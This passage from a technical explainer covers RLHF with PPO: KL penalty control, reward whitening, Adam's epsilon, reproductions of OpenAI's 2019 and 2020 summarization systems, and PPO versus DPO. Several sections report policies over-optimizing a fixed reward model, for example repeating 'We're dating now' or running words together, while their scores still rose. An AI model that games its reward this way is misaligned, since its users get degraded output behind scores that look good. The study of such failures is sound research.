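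Other settings depend on this scale. The code starts with a KL coefficient β of 0.15, and a reward model with twice the spread would make that penalty half as strong relative to the reward. The code also gives some answers a fixed score of −1, which is one standard deviation below the original model's average. Without normalization, if the raw scores averaged −3, a score of −1 would be unusually good.

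The starting weights of the output layers, or heads, affect the first updates. The reward model's head starts with random weights with a standard deviation of 1/√(d + 1), where d is the width of the network. For the small GPT-2, d is 768, so the standard deviation is about 0.036. Huang and colleagues found that the formula in OpenAI's 2020 summarization paper leaves out the square root, which would make the starting weights for this model about 28 times smaller.

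The critic in this system is a second head on the policy's network. The head's weights all start at zero, so it first predicts a reward of 0 for every token. Random weights would have added arbitrary numbers to the first advantages. InstructGPT and PPO-max instead start with a separate critic copied from the reward model.

### The period rule

A 24-token sample often breaks off mid-sentence, which makes it awkward for people to judge. When preparing samples for labelers, Ziegler and colleagues discarded any without a period between tokens 16 and 24, and cut the rest off at that period.

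During PPO, the code handles each answer as follows:

1. It looks for the first period at or after token 16.
2. It replaces everything after that period with padding.
3. It runs the reward model on the shortened answer.
4. If there is no period in the allowed range, it replaces the score with −1.

Huang and colleagues call this rule rejection sampling, as the 2019 paper does when applying it to the labelers' samples. During PPO, though, the code keeps answers that fail the rule and trains on them with the low score, which teaches the policy to finish a sentence in the allotted space. Without the rule, the policy could earn high scores for fragments unlike anything the labelers had judged.

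The rule penalizing samples without a period makes sense only for text that uses periods. In late 2019, gwern adapted the code to write folk music in ABC notation, which spells out tunes in letters and numbers and rarely contains a period. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* reports that every sample got a score of −1, so PPO could not learn to prefer good tunes to bad ones. The 2019 paper mentions the rule, but gwern had overlooked what it would mean for music and eventually removed the penalty from the code.

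Even with this fixed, PPO did not clearly improve the music. In a blind test, gwern preferred the PPO model's music in only 93 of 210 comparisons, and suspected that the reward model had too few ratings to learn from.

### The adaptive KL controller

InstructGPT and PPO-max keep β constant. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds could end at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For the continuation tasks, they chose a target KL divergence and let the program adjust β to reach it. The released code uses this rule after each round:

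new β = β × [ 1 + clip( KL/target − 1, −0.2, 0.2 ) × n/horizon ]

KL is the average divergence from the reference model over a whole answer, n is the number of answers in the round, and the horizon sets how quickly β can change. For both continuation tasks, β starts at 0.15, the target is 6 and the horizon is 10,000.

Suppose the KL divergence is 9 after a round of 512 answers. This exceeds the target of 6 by half, so KL/target − 1 is 0.5, which the code clips to 0.2. Multiplying by 512/10,000 gives 0.01024, so β rises from 0.15 to 0.15 × 1.01024, or about 0.1515. This 1 percent increase in the penalty pulls the policy slightly harder toward the reference model. At a KL divergence of 3, the same calculation would lower β to about 0.1485.

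Clipping limits the change in β to about 1 percent per round, however far the policy is from the target. These changes compound, so if the KL divergence stays above 7.2, β doubles in 68 rounds, less than 4 percent of the run.

The 2019 paper uses a constant of 0.1 in the rule instead of n/horizon. The two are equal when n is about 1,000, so the constant fits the paper's rounds of 1,024 answers. With 512 answers per round, the released code makes adjustments half as strong.

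Huang and colleagues say the controller that adjusts β compares the current policy with the previous one. The 2019 formula instead compares the current policy with the original language model, as the KL penalty does. An implementation that used the previous policy would compute a much smaller KL divergence and keep lowering β.

The right KL target also depends on answer length. A total of 6 allows an average of 0.25 per token over 24 tokens, but only 0.023 over gwern's 256-token pieces. gwern found the original settings far too strict for music and therefore raised the target to 25 and lowered the starting β to 0.02.

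None of this shows that adaptive control produces better answers than a well-chosen constant β. Ziegler and colleagues themselves used a constant β for summarization, 0.03 for Reddit posts and 0.1 for news. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, a 2026 talk on controlling RL training, reports that practitioners later returned to a small constant β, and that many recipes for reasoning models use no KL penalty.

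### The sign of the KL penalty

The post illustrates the KL penalty with a three-token answer, but it mistakenly adds β times each log-ratio to the reward instead of subtracting it. The table uses the post's probabilities and its reward-model score of 0.4, with β set to 0.15.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the reference model | −3.3213 | −4.9980 | −3.8690 |
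| Log-probability under the policy | −3.6528 | −5.0406 | −3.2339 |
| Log-ratio | −0.3315 | −0.0426 | 0.6351 |
| Reward, adding as in the post | −0.050 | −0.006 | 0.495 |
| Reward, subtracting | 0.050 | 0.006 | 0.305 |

With the post's sign, the three rewards sum to 0.439, more than the score of 0.4, so the policy would be rewarded for drifting from the reference model. Subtracting instead gives a total of 0.361, so drifting reduces the reward.

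The 2019 paper's formula subtracts the KL term from the score, and output from OpenAI's code matches it. For the "good man" continuation, the code printed a score of 2.20, a KL of 11.00 and a total of 0.55. Subtracting 0.15 × 11.00 from 2.20 gives 0.55, while adding it would give 3.85.

The reproduction's logs also fit only with subtraction, so the mistake seems to be confined to the explanation. The logs imply a β of about 0.165 in a sentiment run and 0.37 in a descriptiveness run, so the controller had evidently moved β well away from its starting value of 0.15 in the second run. Huang and colleagues repeated the wrong sign in the ICLR 2024 blog track version of the post.

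While developing the 2019 system, OpenAI introduced a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The model still wrote fluent text, but training pushed it toward the lowest ratings. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the bug only after training had finished.

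### Adam's epsilon

Copying all these settings still did not make the PyTorch version train like the original. The remaining difference came from Adam, the optimizer that turns gradients into changes in a model's weights. PyTorch and TensorFlow treat one small constant in Adam differently.

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, m, and another of the squared gradient, v. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so that weights with small and large gradients move at similar speeds. A small constant, eps, prevents division by zero. Both averages start at zero and are too low at first, so Adam corrects them using its decay settings β₁ and β₂, which have nothing to do with the KL coefficient. At step t, with learning rate α, PyTorch changes a weight by

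α · [ m / (1 − β₁ᵗ) ] / ( √( v / (1 − β₂ᵗ) ) + eps )

Multiplying the top and bottom by √(1 − β₂ᵗ) makes this easier to compare with TensorFlow:

PyTorch: α · [ m / (1 − β₁ᵗ) ] · √(1 − β₂ᵗ) / ( √v + eps · √(1 − β₂ᵗ) )

TensorFlow: α · [ m / (1 − β₁ᵗ) ] · √(1 − β₂ᵗ) / ( √v + eps )

The formulas are the same except for the last term, where PyTorch shrinks eps by a factor of √(1 − β₂ᵗ). With the usual β₂ of 0.999, this factor is √0.001, or 0.032, at the first step. If a programmer enters the same eps in both libraries, PyTorch's effective value is therefore about 32 times smaller at the start. The gap closes slowly:

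| Optimizer step | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's effective eps as a share of TensorFlow's | 3% | 10% | 31% | 80% |

A smaller eps means larger steps, but only for weights with small gradients. With an eps of 0.00001, a weight with a gradient of 0.01 moves at the first step by about 97 percent of the learning rate in TensorFlow and 99.9 percent in PyTorch. With a gradient of 0.00001, the figures are about 3 percent and 50 percent, so the weight moves 16 times further in PyTorch. OpenAI's code also starts at its highest learning rate and lowers it to zero over the run, so the difference is largest at the start.

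Huang and colleagues tested this by saving prompts, answers and rewards from OpenAI's program and using the same data to train their own. They tried PyTorch's Adam and a version they had written to follow TensorFlow's formula. After two epochs of training, they compared the updated policy with the initial one:

| | OpenAI's code, TensorFlow | PyTorch's Adam | TensorFlow-style Adam in PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
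| Approximate KL from the initial policy | 0.0004 | 0.0024 | 0.0004 |
| Share of ratios clipped | 0.46% | 2.0% | 0.52% |
| Largest ratio | 1.23 | 1.81 | 1.25 |
| Smallest ratio | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

With PyTorch's Adam, the policy moved about six times as far, measured by KL divergence, as it did with TensorFlow's Adam, and PPO clipped more than four times as many ratios. Changing only the optimizer's formula removed nearly all of the difference, which is strong evidence that eps caused it.

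The effect on the finished model is less certain. The small GPT-2 performed about equally well with both versions of Adam. With GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, PyTorch's version caused larger early spikes in the reward and in the KL divergence from the reference model. In one sentiment run, the KL divergence reached 17.5, almost three times the target, which the team took as a sign of over-optimization. They concluded that the problem is worse in larger models, but two sizes of one model family are weak evidence for a general rule.

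They also suspected that these aggressive updates contribute to runs in which the estimated KL divergence turns negative, but they did not test this. They did not try learning-rate warmup either, which might reduce the problem by keeping the learning rate low while the gap in eps is widest.

TensorFlow and PyTorch also calculate variance differently by default, which affects how the code whitens rewards and advantages. TensorFlow divides by the number of values, while PyTorch divides by one less than that number. In the post's example of nine values, this changes the variance from 0.0667 to 0.0750, but the difference is negligible for the roughly 12,000 tokens in a round.

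### Tested and copied details

The Adam comparison is the only controlled ablation in the catalog. The evidence on temperature comes from an informal test without published figures. The team copied the other details from OpenAI's code and did not report what happens without them. These details include padding and positions, fixed-length sampling, dropout, the starting weights, reward normalization, the period rule and the adaptive controller.

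The matching curves show that the full set of details was enough to reproduce the behavior of OpenAI's program, but not which details were necessary, because the team changed none of the others separately. Some probably matter a great deal. Wrong positions, for instance, change every probability after the padding. Starting the critic's weights at zero may matter much less, because training changes them from the first update.

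A faithful copy also keeps choices that may have been accidental, such as the shared shuffling seed. Even if a detail did improve training, it might not help chat models, because the tests covered only 24-token continuations by small models and chat answers can be many times longer.

### The summarization runs

Huang and colleagues did not try to reproduce the summarization tasks because they found the training slow and brittle. One run took almost four days and used only about 30 percent of the GPUs' capacity. The machine cost $31.21 an hour, or about $3,000 for the run.

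The reward rose during that run, but the summaries were poor. When one Reddit user asked whether it was acceptable to cut off contact with relatives online, the model repeated "We're dating now" over and over. The reward model scored this at 2.09, and the total reward was still 1.50 after a KL penalty for a divergence of 19.45. Another answer began with a sensible remark about a card game, followed by an EOS token and then an unrelated news story about a family in jail. This can happen with fixed-length sampling because the program keeps generating text after the answer has ended.

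By contrast, the summarization models that Ziegler and colleagues trained in 2019 became "smart copiers" that mostly copied whole sentences from the source and skipped irrelevant openings. Copies made up 71 percent of the summary sentences for Reddit posts and 98 percent for news articles. Copying kept the summaries accurate, and labelers preferred them to summaries written by people.

The reproduction may be faithful even though the run failed. The run appears to have used OpenAI's own program, since it needed the same rare type of machine. That program supports only the 124-million-parameter model and a reward model trained once, before PPO begins. Ziegler and colleagues got their best summaries from a model six times larger and kept collecting human choices as the policy changed. On Reddit summaries, labelers preferred the model trained with fresh data over the one trained only with data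 collected beforehand 64 percent of the time. A policy that drifts into repetition can exploit a fixed reward model indefinitely, while new human ratings could correct the reward model's mistake.

In March 2024, Huang and colleagues, now a larger group, returned to Reddit summarization in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*.

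## What did it take to reproduce OpenAI's summarization results?

For their second attempt at summarization, Huang and colleagues chose a newer OpenAI system that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues presented in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary headed "TL;DR", for "too long; didn't read". OpenAI trained models to write these summaries, and human judges compared them with the ones the posters wrote. The judges preferred the summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model 61 percent of the time, and those from a supervised model ten times as large 43 percent of the time.

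OpenAI released its human comparisons and the code for running its 1.3-billion-parameter models, but no training code, so Huang and colleagues couldn't run the original training program alongside their own, as they had done in 2023. They reconstructed the procedure from the paper, the released code and the released model's output. They aimed to show that larger models do better at every stage, as OpenAI had reported.

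The reproduction used three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, with 1 billion (1B), 2.8B and 6.9B parameters. For each size, the SFT model, the reward model and the policy were trained with four random seeds, for a total of twelve full runs.

### The settings

Most of the PPO settings come straight from OpenAI's paper:

| | OpenAI, 2020 | Reproduction, 2024 |
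|---|---|---|
| Policy size | 1.3B and 6.7B | 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B |
| Starting learning rate | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ and 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Answers per round | 512 and 256 | 512 |
| Passes over each round's answers | 4 | 4 |
| Total answers | 1 million | 1 million |
| KL coefficient β, held constant | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| λ | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Discount γ | 1 | 1 |

OpenAI's list of PPO settings leaves out several. Huang and colleagues set the clipping limit ε to 0.2 and the sampling temperature to 0.7. They also clipped the critic's predictions at 0.2 and gave the critic's loss a weight of 0.1. They did not split the 512 answers into minibatches, so each pass made one update. The whole run took about 1,950 rounds and 7,800 updates. They used AdamW, a common variant of Adam, with an eps of 0.00001, instead of the TensorFlow-style version they had needed five months earlier.

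The reproduction departs from the original mainly in its learning rate. Stiennon and colleagues tried at least seven learning rates for each SFT and reward model. They also trained each reward model with 3 to 10 seeds and kept the best. Huang and colleagues used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ for all three stages at all three model sizes, and reported every seed. One learning rate that works across sizes makes the recipe easy to repeat, but they did not compare it with others, so a better one may exist.

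The two systems also differ in their prompts, apparently by accident. Huang and colleagues guessed that OpenAI had reused the 116,722 posts from supervised fine-tuning, so they used each post about 8.6 times to generate a million answers. OpenAI's appendix describes a larger set for PPO, which needs no human-written summaries. That set had 287,790 posts, with about 5 percent held out for validation. A million answers would use each of the remaining posts about 3.7 times, but the smaller set was evidently enough to reproduce the results.

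### Where an answer ends

Many of the details in the catalog concern the end of the summary. The SFT model has to learn to produce an end-of-sequence (EOS) token, the reward model has to give its score at that token, and PPO needs a rule for summaries that lack one.

Supervised fine-tuning ignores padding tokens in the loss. If the EOS token doubled as padding, it would also ignore the real EOS at the end of each summary, and the model would never learn to stop. Huang and colleagues warn that such models often keep writing. They used a separate padding token, and their trained models learned to end their summaries.

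The reward model returns a number at every token, but its training compares only the numbers at the EOS tokens. The others mean little, and Huang and colleagues found them almost always negative. These are a 1B reward model's outputs at the end of one summary:

| Token | leave | me | alone | ? | EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | −4.63 | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

The summary's score is 0.65. A program that read the output two places too early would return −1.83, and PPO would treat a decent summary as a poor one. Huang and colleagues' 2023 post described OpenAI's summarization code as taking the score from the token just before the EOS token. Either position could presumably work, as long as the reward model was trained at the same one.

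During PPO, they believe, OpenAI's program handled each answer as follows:

1. It samples 48 tokens, continuing past any EOS token. The reproduction samples 53, because Pythia splits the same text into slightly more tokens.
2. It replaces everything after the first EOS token with padding.
3. It runs the reward model on what remains.
4. If there is no EOS token, it replaces the score with −1.

The 2023 post described the code as stopping at the EOS token. The code actually generates more tokens after it and then discards them, so the training data would be the same either way.

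Huang and colleagues inferred the −1 in step 4. They noticed that summaries from OpenAI's released model always stay under 48 tokens and end with an EOS token, and suspected that OpenAI had used a version of the 2019 rule, which gave −1 to passages without a period. Such a rule would explain the pattern, but so might a reward model that gives unfinished text low scores. Whatever OpenAI did, the rule gives PPO a defined reward for answers that the reward model was never trained to score, and it discourages summaries that run past the limit.

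In 2019, a score of −1 was always one standard deviation below the original model's average. The 2020 system shifts the scores so that the human-written summaries average 0, but doesn't rescale them. In two published examples, Huang and colleagues' 6.9B reward model gave −3.42 and −3.99 to summaries that the 1B SFT model had finished properly. A policy training against that reward model would have received a higher score, −1, for leaving them unfinished. This incentive disappears once the policy's summaries regularly score above −1, and the runs evidently reached that point.

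A larger penalty would be safer. *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, a guide to training software from the Allen Institute for AI, gives −10 as an example. Huang and colleagues did not report runs with a different penalty or with none.

### Dropout and the critic

The reproduction turns dropout off in all three stages, though only PPO strictly needs this. With a single minibatch, this is easy to check in the first of the four passes. The policy hasn't changed since it generated the answers, so every probability ratio should equal 1. With dropout on, the ratios would scatter around 1.

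The critic is a separate network of the same size as the policy and starts as a copy of the reward model. In the 2019 system, the critic and the policy shared one network. Stiennon and colleagues compared the two designs and found that separate networks earned clearly more reward but used more memory. They reasoned that early updates to a shared critic could damage the policy. They measured only the reward model's own score, so the comparison shows which design optimizes that score better, but is weaker evidence about the quality of the summaries. The comparison may also have tested two changes at once, since only a separate critic can start as a copy of the reward model.

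Huang and colleagues also started the critic from the reward model's weights, citing earlier work in favor of this choice but not testing it themselves. In the PPO-max experiments, a critic copied from the SFT model had worked about as well. Copying the reward model may help less than expected because its outputs partway through a summary can be far from the final score. At the first words of the summary above, they range from about −4.5 to −7, although the complete summary scores 0.65. A critic with the same weights would start with predictions that are much too low, and would have to learn nearly all of its token-by-token predictions during PPO.

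### How good were the summaries?

OpenAI had paid people to judge its summaries. Huang and colleagues instead had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, compare each summary with the human-written one for the same post. They asked it about accuracy, coverage and coherence, and shuffled the order of the two summaries because language models used as judges can favor one position.

When GPT-3.5 judged the summaries, the best 6.9B policy won nearly 80 percent of its comparisons. Win rates generally rose with model size, and the 2.8B and 6.9B policies beat OpenAI's released 1.3B model. OpenAI's 6.7B policy had won about 70 percent of its comparisons, but with human judges, so the two figures don't show that the reproduction surpassed the original.

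An inaccurate summary can still score well. In one published example, a Reddit user woke to their mother's loud television and took revenge by playing "Gangnam Style" until the walls vibrated, and the mother then shut off the internet. The 1B policy's summary wrongly attributes the wall-shaking noise to the mother and leaves out the revenge. The 6.9B reward model still gave it 1.33, almost the same as the human summary's 1.34 and far above the −3.99 for the SFT model's summary.

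PPO changed few of the pretrained model's token choices. Huang and colleagues compared each token in their models' summaries with the pretrained model's predictions, and most matched its top prediction. The differences came mainly at the start of a summary and at the end, where the pretrained model would have kept writing. They concluded that the ability to summarize comes mostly from pretraining.

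As with the 2019 system, a successful reproduction shows that the full set of choices is enough, but not that each one is necessary. Six of the catalog's 25 numbered entries describe the PPO stage, and the rest cover data, SFT and reward models. The team reported results with and without only one PPO entry, reward whitening, so the effects of the EOS penalty, the critic's starting weights and the clipping of its loss remain unknown in this reproduction.

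### Longer summaries win more often

PPO made the summaries longer, which complicates any comparison with the SFT models. A longer summary can include more of the post, so judges may prefer it even if the writing is no better.

The bias toward longer summaries begins in the reward model, and PPO then amplifies it. Stiennon and colleagues asked people to improve existing summaries with small edits, then tested whether their reward model preferred the edited versions. When an edit lengthened the summary, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the edited version 89 percent of the time, about as often as human judges did. When an edit shortened the summary, the reward model preferred the edited version 66 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for people.

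To estimate how much of the improvement was due to length, they fitted a statistical model to the human comparisons:

log-odds that A beats B = q_A − q_B + w · log( length of A / length of B )

Here q_A and q_B stand for the quality of the two systems and w for the effect of length. Setting the lengths equal removes the last term, leaving only the difference in quality. With this correction, the 6.7-billion-parameter policy's win rate against human-written summaries fell by about 5 points, to roughly 65 percent. According to Stiennon and colleagues, length explained about a third of the policy's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

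The length correction may be too large. If a summary is longer because it includes an important fact, the formula attributes part of the fact's benefit to length. It also assumes that extra length helps every system equally.

Huang and colleagues plotted win rates against the ratio of each summary's length to that of the human-written one. The 6.9B policy beat the SFT model at every length, so length alone does not explain its advantage. Its win rate also rose with length. GPT-3.5 may be biased toward long summaries, or the longer ones may have been better, and results from a single automated judge cannot distinguish between these explanations.

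### Whitening rewards and advantages

The one PPO ablation in the catalog turned out to be largely about length too. OpenAI's 2019 code passes both rewards and advantages through the same whitening function. For each number x in a minibatch with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it computes

whiten(x) = (x − μ) / √(σ² + 10⁻⁸)

The tiny constant prevents division by zero. The code leaves the whitened advantages with a mean of 0 but adds μ back to the whitened rewards, so only their spread changes. The rewards already include the KL penalties at this point, so whitening rescales the score and the penalty together, unlike PPO-max's normalization.

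Huang and colleagues whitened advantages as a standard step and treated reward whitening as optional. With reward whitening, the summaries became shorter and their win rate dropped. At equal length, though, summaries were about as good with reward whitening as without it, so most of the drop in win rate seems to come from the summaries being shorter.

The team did not explain why whitening shortened the summaries, but the formula suggests a possible reason. Leaving out the tiny constant, a whitened reward with the mean restored is

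(x − μ)/σ + μ = x/σ + μ(1 − 1/σ)

The first part is ordinary scaling. The second part is a constant added at every token, so it is added T times over an answer of T tokens.

Suppose the rewards in a minibatch average 0.05 per token with a standard deviation of 0.4. That is roughly what one would see if summaries averaged 40 tokens and a score of 2, since nearly all the reward falls on the last token and the rest is close to 0. The constant is then 0.05 × (1 − 2.5) = −0.075. Two summaries with the same total reward but different lengths would come out as follows:

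| | 20 tokens | 40 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward before whitening | 2 | 2 |
| After dividing by σ | 5 | 5 |
| Constant, added once per token | −1.5 | −3 |
| Total reward after whitening | 3.5 | 2 |

The longer summary loses 1.5 points only because it is longer. Whitening the advantages afterward doesn't remove the incentive to stop early, because continuing still subtracts another 0.075 per token.

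The sign of the constant depends on the average reward. If rewards averaged −0.05 per token, the constant would be +0.075 and the 40-token summary would score higher, 8 to 6.5. A run that starts with negative scores could therefore favor longer summaries at first and shorter ones later. The calculation also assumes that whitening skips the padding. If the program added and counted the constant at all 53 positions, each summary would get the same total regardless of length.

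This explanation comes from arithmetic, and Huang and colleagues did not test it. It fits their result if average rewards were positive for most of training, which is plausible because human-written summaries have an average reward of 0 and the larger policies usually beat them. But whitening also rescales the rewards, by a factor of 2.5 in the example, while the critic starts with weights fitted to the original scale. This mismatch could affect training in other ways.

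Dividing rewards by σ alone would help separate the two explanations. According to Engstrom and colleagues, the standard PPO code for games and robots does something close to this. It divides rewards by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum, "without subtracting and re-adding the mean", so it adds no constant. If summaries stayed long under that scaling, the restored mean would be the likely cause.

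### The 1B runs that failed

Two of the four 1B runs produced poor summaries, which GPT-3.5 preferred to the human-written ones less than 20 percent of the time. Their KL divergences from the SFT model reached about 50 and 85, which at β = 0.05 reduced their reward by 2.5 and 4.25 points. Even after this penalty, both runs ended with a higher total reward, the quantity PPO maximizes, than the other two.

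The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so a total KL divergence of 50 means at least 0.94 per token, and 85 means at least 1.6. On average, the two policies therefore gave the tokens they wrote at least about 2.6 and 5 times the probability that the SFT model did. Huang and colleagues read the output and found strings of words without spaces, such as "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia", an obvious sign of over-optimization.

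The small reward models are an obvious suspect. Huang and colleagues measured how often each size agreed with human choices on validation data, and how often it agreed with GPT-3.5:

| Reward model | 1B | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | 62.8% | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| Agreement with GPT-3.5 | about 40% | 72.6% | 76.7% |

They concluded that the 1B model had learned preferences contrary to GPT-3.5's. The 40 percent figure is odd, because a model that agrees with people more often than chance would normally also agree with another reasonable judge more often than chance. It does mean that the 1B policies were trained toward preferences that differed from those of GPT-3.5, which graded them.

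Agreement with people varied by only about 0.2 percentage points among the four 1B reward models, so accuracy alone can't explain why two seeds failed and two did not. Each seed had its own SFT model and order of training data, so the difference could have started at any stage. The learning rate does not look especially high, since OpenAI used one five times higher for a policy of similar size.

Stiennon and colleagues had already produced this kind of failure on purpose. They trained a series of policies against an early reward model with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked people to judge the summaries. The summaries improved at first, but with further optimization they got worse while their predicted quality kept rising, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. Huang and colleagues' failures happened at a β of 0.05, the value OpenAI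 used for its main results, so a penalty strong enough for one reward model can be too weak for another.

There is no fixed KL divergence at which a policy's summaries get worse. Stiennon and colleagues also tried best-of-N sampling, which doesn't use PPO. It samples N summaries from the SFT model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Its KL divergence from the SFT model is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 6.6 for the best of 2,048. At the same average reward, human judges found its summaries about as good as PPO's, though PPO had moved further from the SFT model. Some of PPO's movement away from the SFT model seems neither to improve nor to harm the summaries.

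Detecting the failed runs required a judge other than the reward model, or a person reading the output. Weights & Biases' *Learning to Summarize using trlx* describes another open version of this task, in which the developers chose the final model by its average reward on the validation posts. Among the four 1B runs, that rule would have favored the two that failed.

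## Which settings made PPO stronger than direct preference optimization?

Many open projects moved from PPO to direct preference optimization (DPO) while Huang and colleagues were reconstructing OpenAI's systems. DPO trains the policy directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model, a critic or newly sampled answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method and reported that it matched or beat PPO. Two studies in 2024 compared the methods again, with more attention to how PPO was set up, and both found that PPO performed better.

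### How DPO works

DPO has the same goal as PPO, a high reward-model score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The policy that best meets this goal has a known formula:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( R(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

Z(x) scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is impractical. But the formula can be solved for the reward:

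R(x, y) = β · log[ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β · log Z(x)

The loss for training a reward model uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into that loss and trained the policy with it:

loss = −log σ( β · log[ π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x) ] − β · log[ π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) ] )

As before, y₁ is the answer the labeler preferred. Training starts with both log-ratios at 0 and a loss of 0.693. Suppose the preferred answer's log-ratio rises to 2 and the other answer's falls to −1. With β = 0.1, the difference inside σ is 0.3 and the loss drops to 0.554.

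Rafailov and colleagues tested direct preference optimization (DPO) on Reddit summaries, among other tasks. With GPT-4 as the judge, the DPO model's summaries beat human-written ones about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO. When people compared the two models' summaries directly, they chose DPO's 58 percent of the time.

The evidence on dialogue was weaker. Rafailov and colleagues tested a public PPO model instead of training their own, and found no prompt or sampling temperature that made it beat the base model, which had no preference training. They then used best-of-128 sampling as a rough stand-in for PPO, so the comparison does not show how well a carefully trained PPO model would have done.

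### Three additions to a weak baseline

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, started from a version of PPO that performed badly on some tasks and added three parts in turn. Their baseline followed DeepSpeed-Chat, Microsoft's open training software, with a clipped critic loss and a batch of 64 answers. The additions were:

1. advantage normalization
2. a larger batch, 512 answers by default
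3. a reference model that slowly follows the policy

They tested each version on one chat task and two programming tasks. For chat, they trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and scored the answers with a separate reward model from the OpenAssistant project. For programming, they trained Code Llama 34B on problems from APPS and CodeContests. The reward for these tasks came from running the code, so PPO needed no reward model. On APPS, a program received a reward of 10 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise.

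The programming columns below give the share of problems that at least one generated program solved, with 5 programs per problem for APPS and 1,000 for CodeContests.

| | Chat score | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Baseline PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 2.4% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
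| + large batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 14.6% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

The additions mattered far more for programming than for chat. On chat, baseline PPO already achieved 94 percent of the full recipe's improvement over the SFT model. On introductory APPS problems, baseline PPO's success rate was less than half the SFT model's. Advantage normalization raised it to about the SFT model's level, and only the later additions raised it clearly above that level.

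Xu and colleagues added the parts in one fixed order, so each row shows the effect of adding a part to those above it. They did not test a large batch without advantage normalization, which might have recovered much of the lost performance and made normalization look less important. They also did not test the moving reference with a small batch.

The paper reports no repeated runs, and some of the differences are small. The CodeContests validation set has 117 problems, and the reported percentages match whole numbers of problems, so the moving reference's gain there is about two problems. When success was measured over 10 attempts per problem instead of 1,000, the large batch lowered the rate from 6.8 to 5.1 percent, which is also two problems. APPS has 5,000 test problems, so its results are steadier, though a different random seed could still change them. The chat gain of 0.002 from the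 moving reference is too small to count as evidence.

### Why programming might need a large batch

Most programs written for a hard problem fail and receive no reward. If one program in 25 passes its tests, a batch of 64 would contain two or three successes on average, and about 7 percent of such batches would contain none. A batch of 512 would contain about 20 on average and would almost always contain at least one. Chat scores vary from answer to answer, so even a small batch provides many useful comparisons. This is a plausible reason for the difference between the tasks, but Xu and colleagues did not test it.

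Batch size also affects the number of updates. For the same number of passes through the same prompts, a run with a batch size of 512 takes an eighth as many rounds as one with 64. The default policy learning rate in these experiments, 1 × 10⁻⁵, was 20 times the rate in PPO-max. If the small-batch runs also used it, they may have failed partly because they took too many large steps, and a lower learning rate might also have helped.

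In a separate test on APPS with a 13-billion-parameter model, larger batches improved results at all three difficulty levels. With a batch size of 64, PPO could leave the model worse than before training.

### Did the additions decide the contest with DPO?

For chat, baseline PPO already scored higher than DPO, so the settings were not what put it ahead. Baseline PPO also beat an iterative version of DPO, in which the model repeatedly generates new pairs of answers, a reward model picks the better answer in each pair, and the model trains on those pairs.

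| | SFT | DPO | Iterative DPO | Baseline PPO | Full PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat score | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.706 | 0.718 |
| APPS, introductory | 38.6% | not tested | 34.2% | 18.0% | 44.4% |

On introductory programming problems, baseline PPO would have lost badly to iterative DPO, but full PPO, with the additions, won by about 10 points. On the CodeContests test set, full PPO solved 22.4 percent of problems, compared with 15.2 percent for the SFT model and 3.2 percent for iterative DPO. Ordinary DPO solved none and produced meaningless fragments of code.

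On introductory APPS problems, even full PPO improved on supervised fine-tuning only for the larger models. It raised the 34B model's score from 38.6 to 44.4 percent and the 13B model's from 33.7 to 36.4 percent, but the 7B model's score fell from 30.0 to 29.4 percent.

PPO's lead on chat looks less secure when GPT-4 compares the answers directly. On 100 prompts, it preferred full PPO's answer 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. Human raters, four for each pair, gave similar results, preferring PPO 45 percent of the time and DPO 29 percent. Against iterative DPO, PPO's lead among human raters was only 38 to 33 percent.

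Xu and colleagues traced DPO's weakness to its loss, which constrains only the answers in a fixed set of comparisons. If the set ranks answer A above answer B but doesn't include C, the policy can reach a very low loss by making B improbable, even if most of the probability goes to C. PPO samples answers from the policy during training, so C would turn up and receive a score and a KL penalty.

A test on SafeRLHF, a set of comparisons about safety, supports this explanation. DPO produced safe answers to 55.4 percent of prompts when it started from a model fine-tuned on unrelated instructions, and 71.8 percent when that model was also fine-tuned on safe answers from SafeRLHF. PPO reached more than 99 percent from either starting point. Over-optimization is still possible with PPO because it depends on a reward model trained on the same comparisons.

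### A reference model that follows the policy

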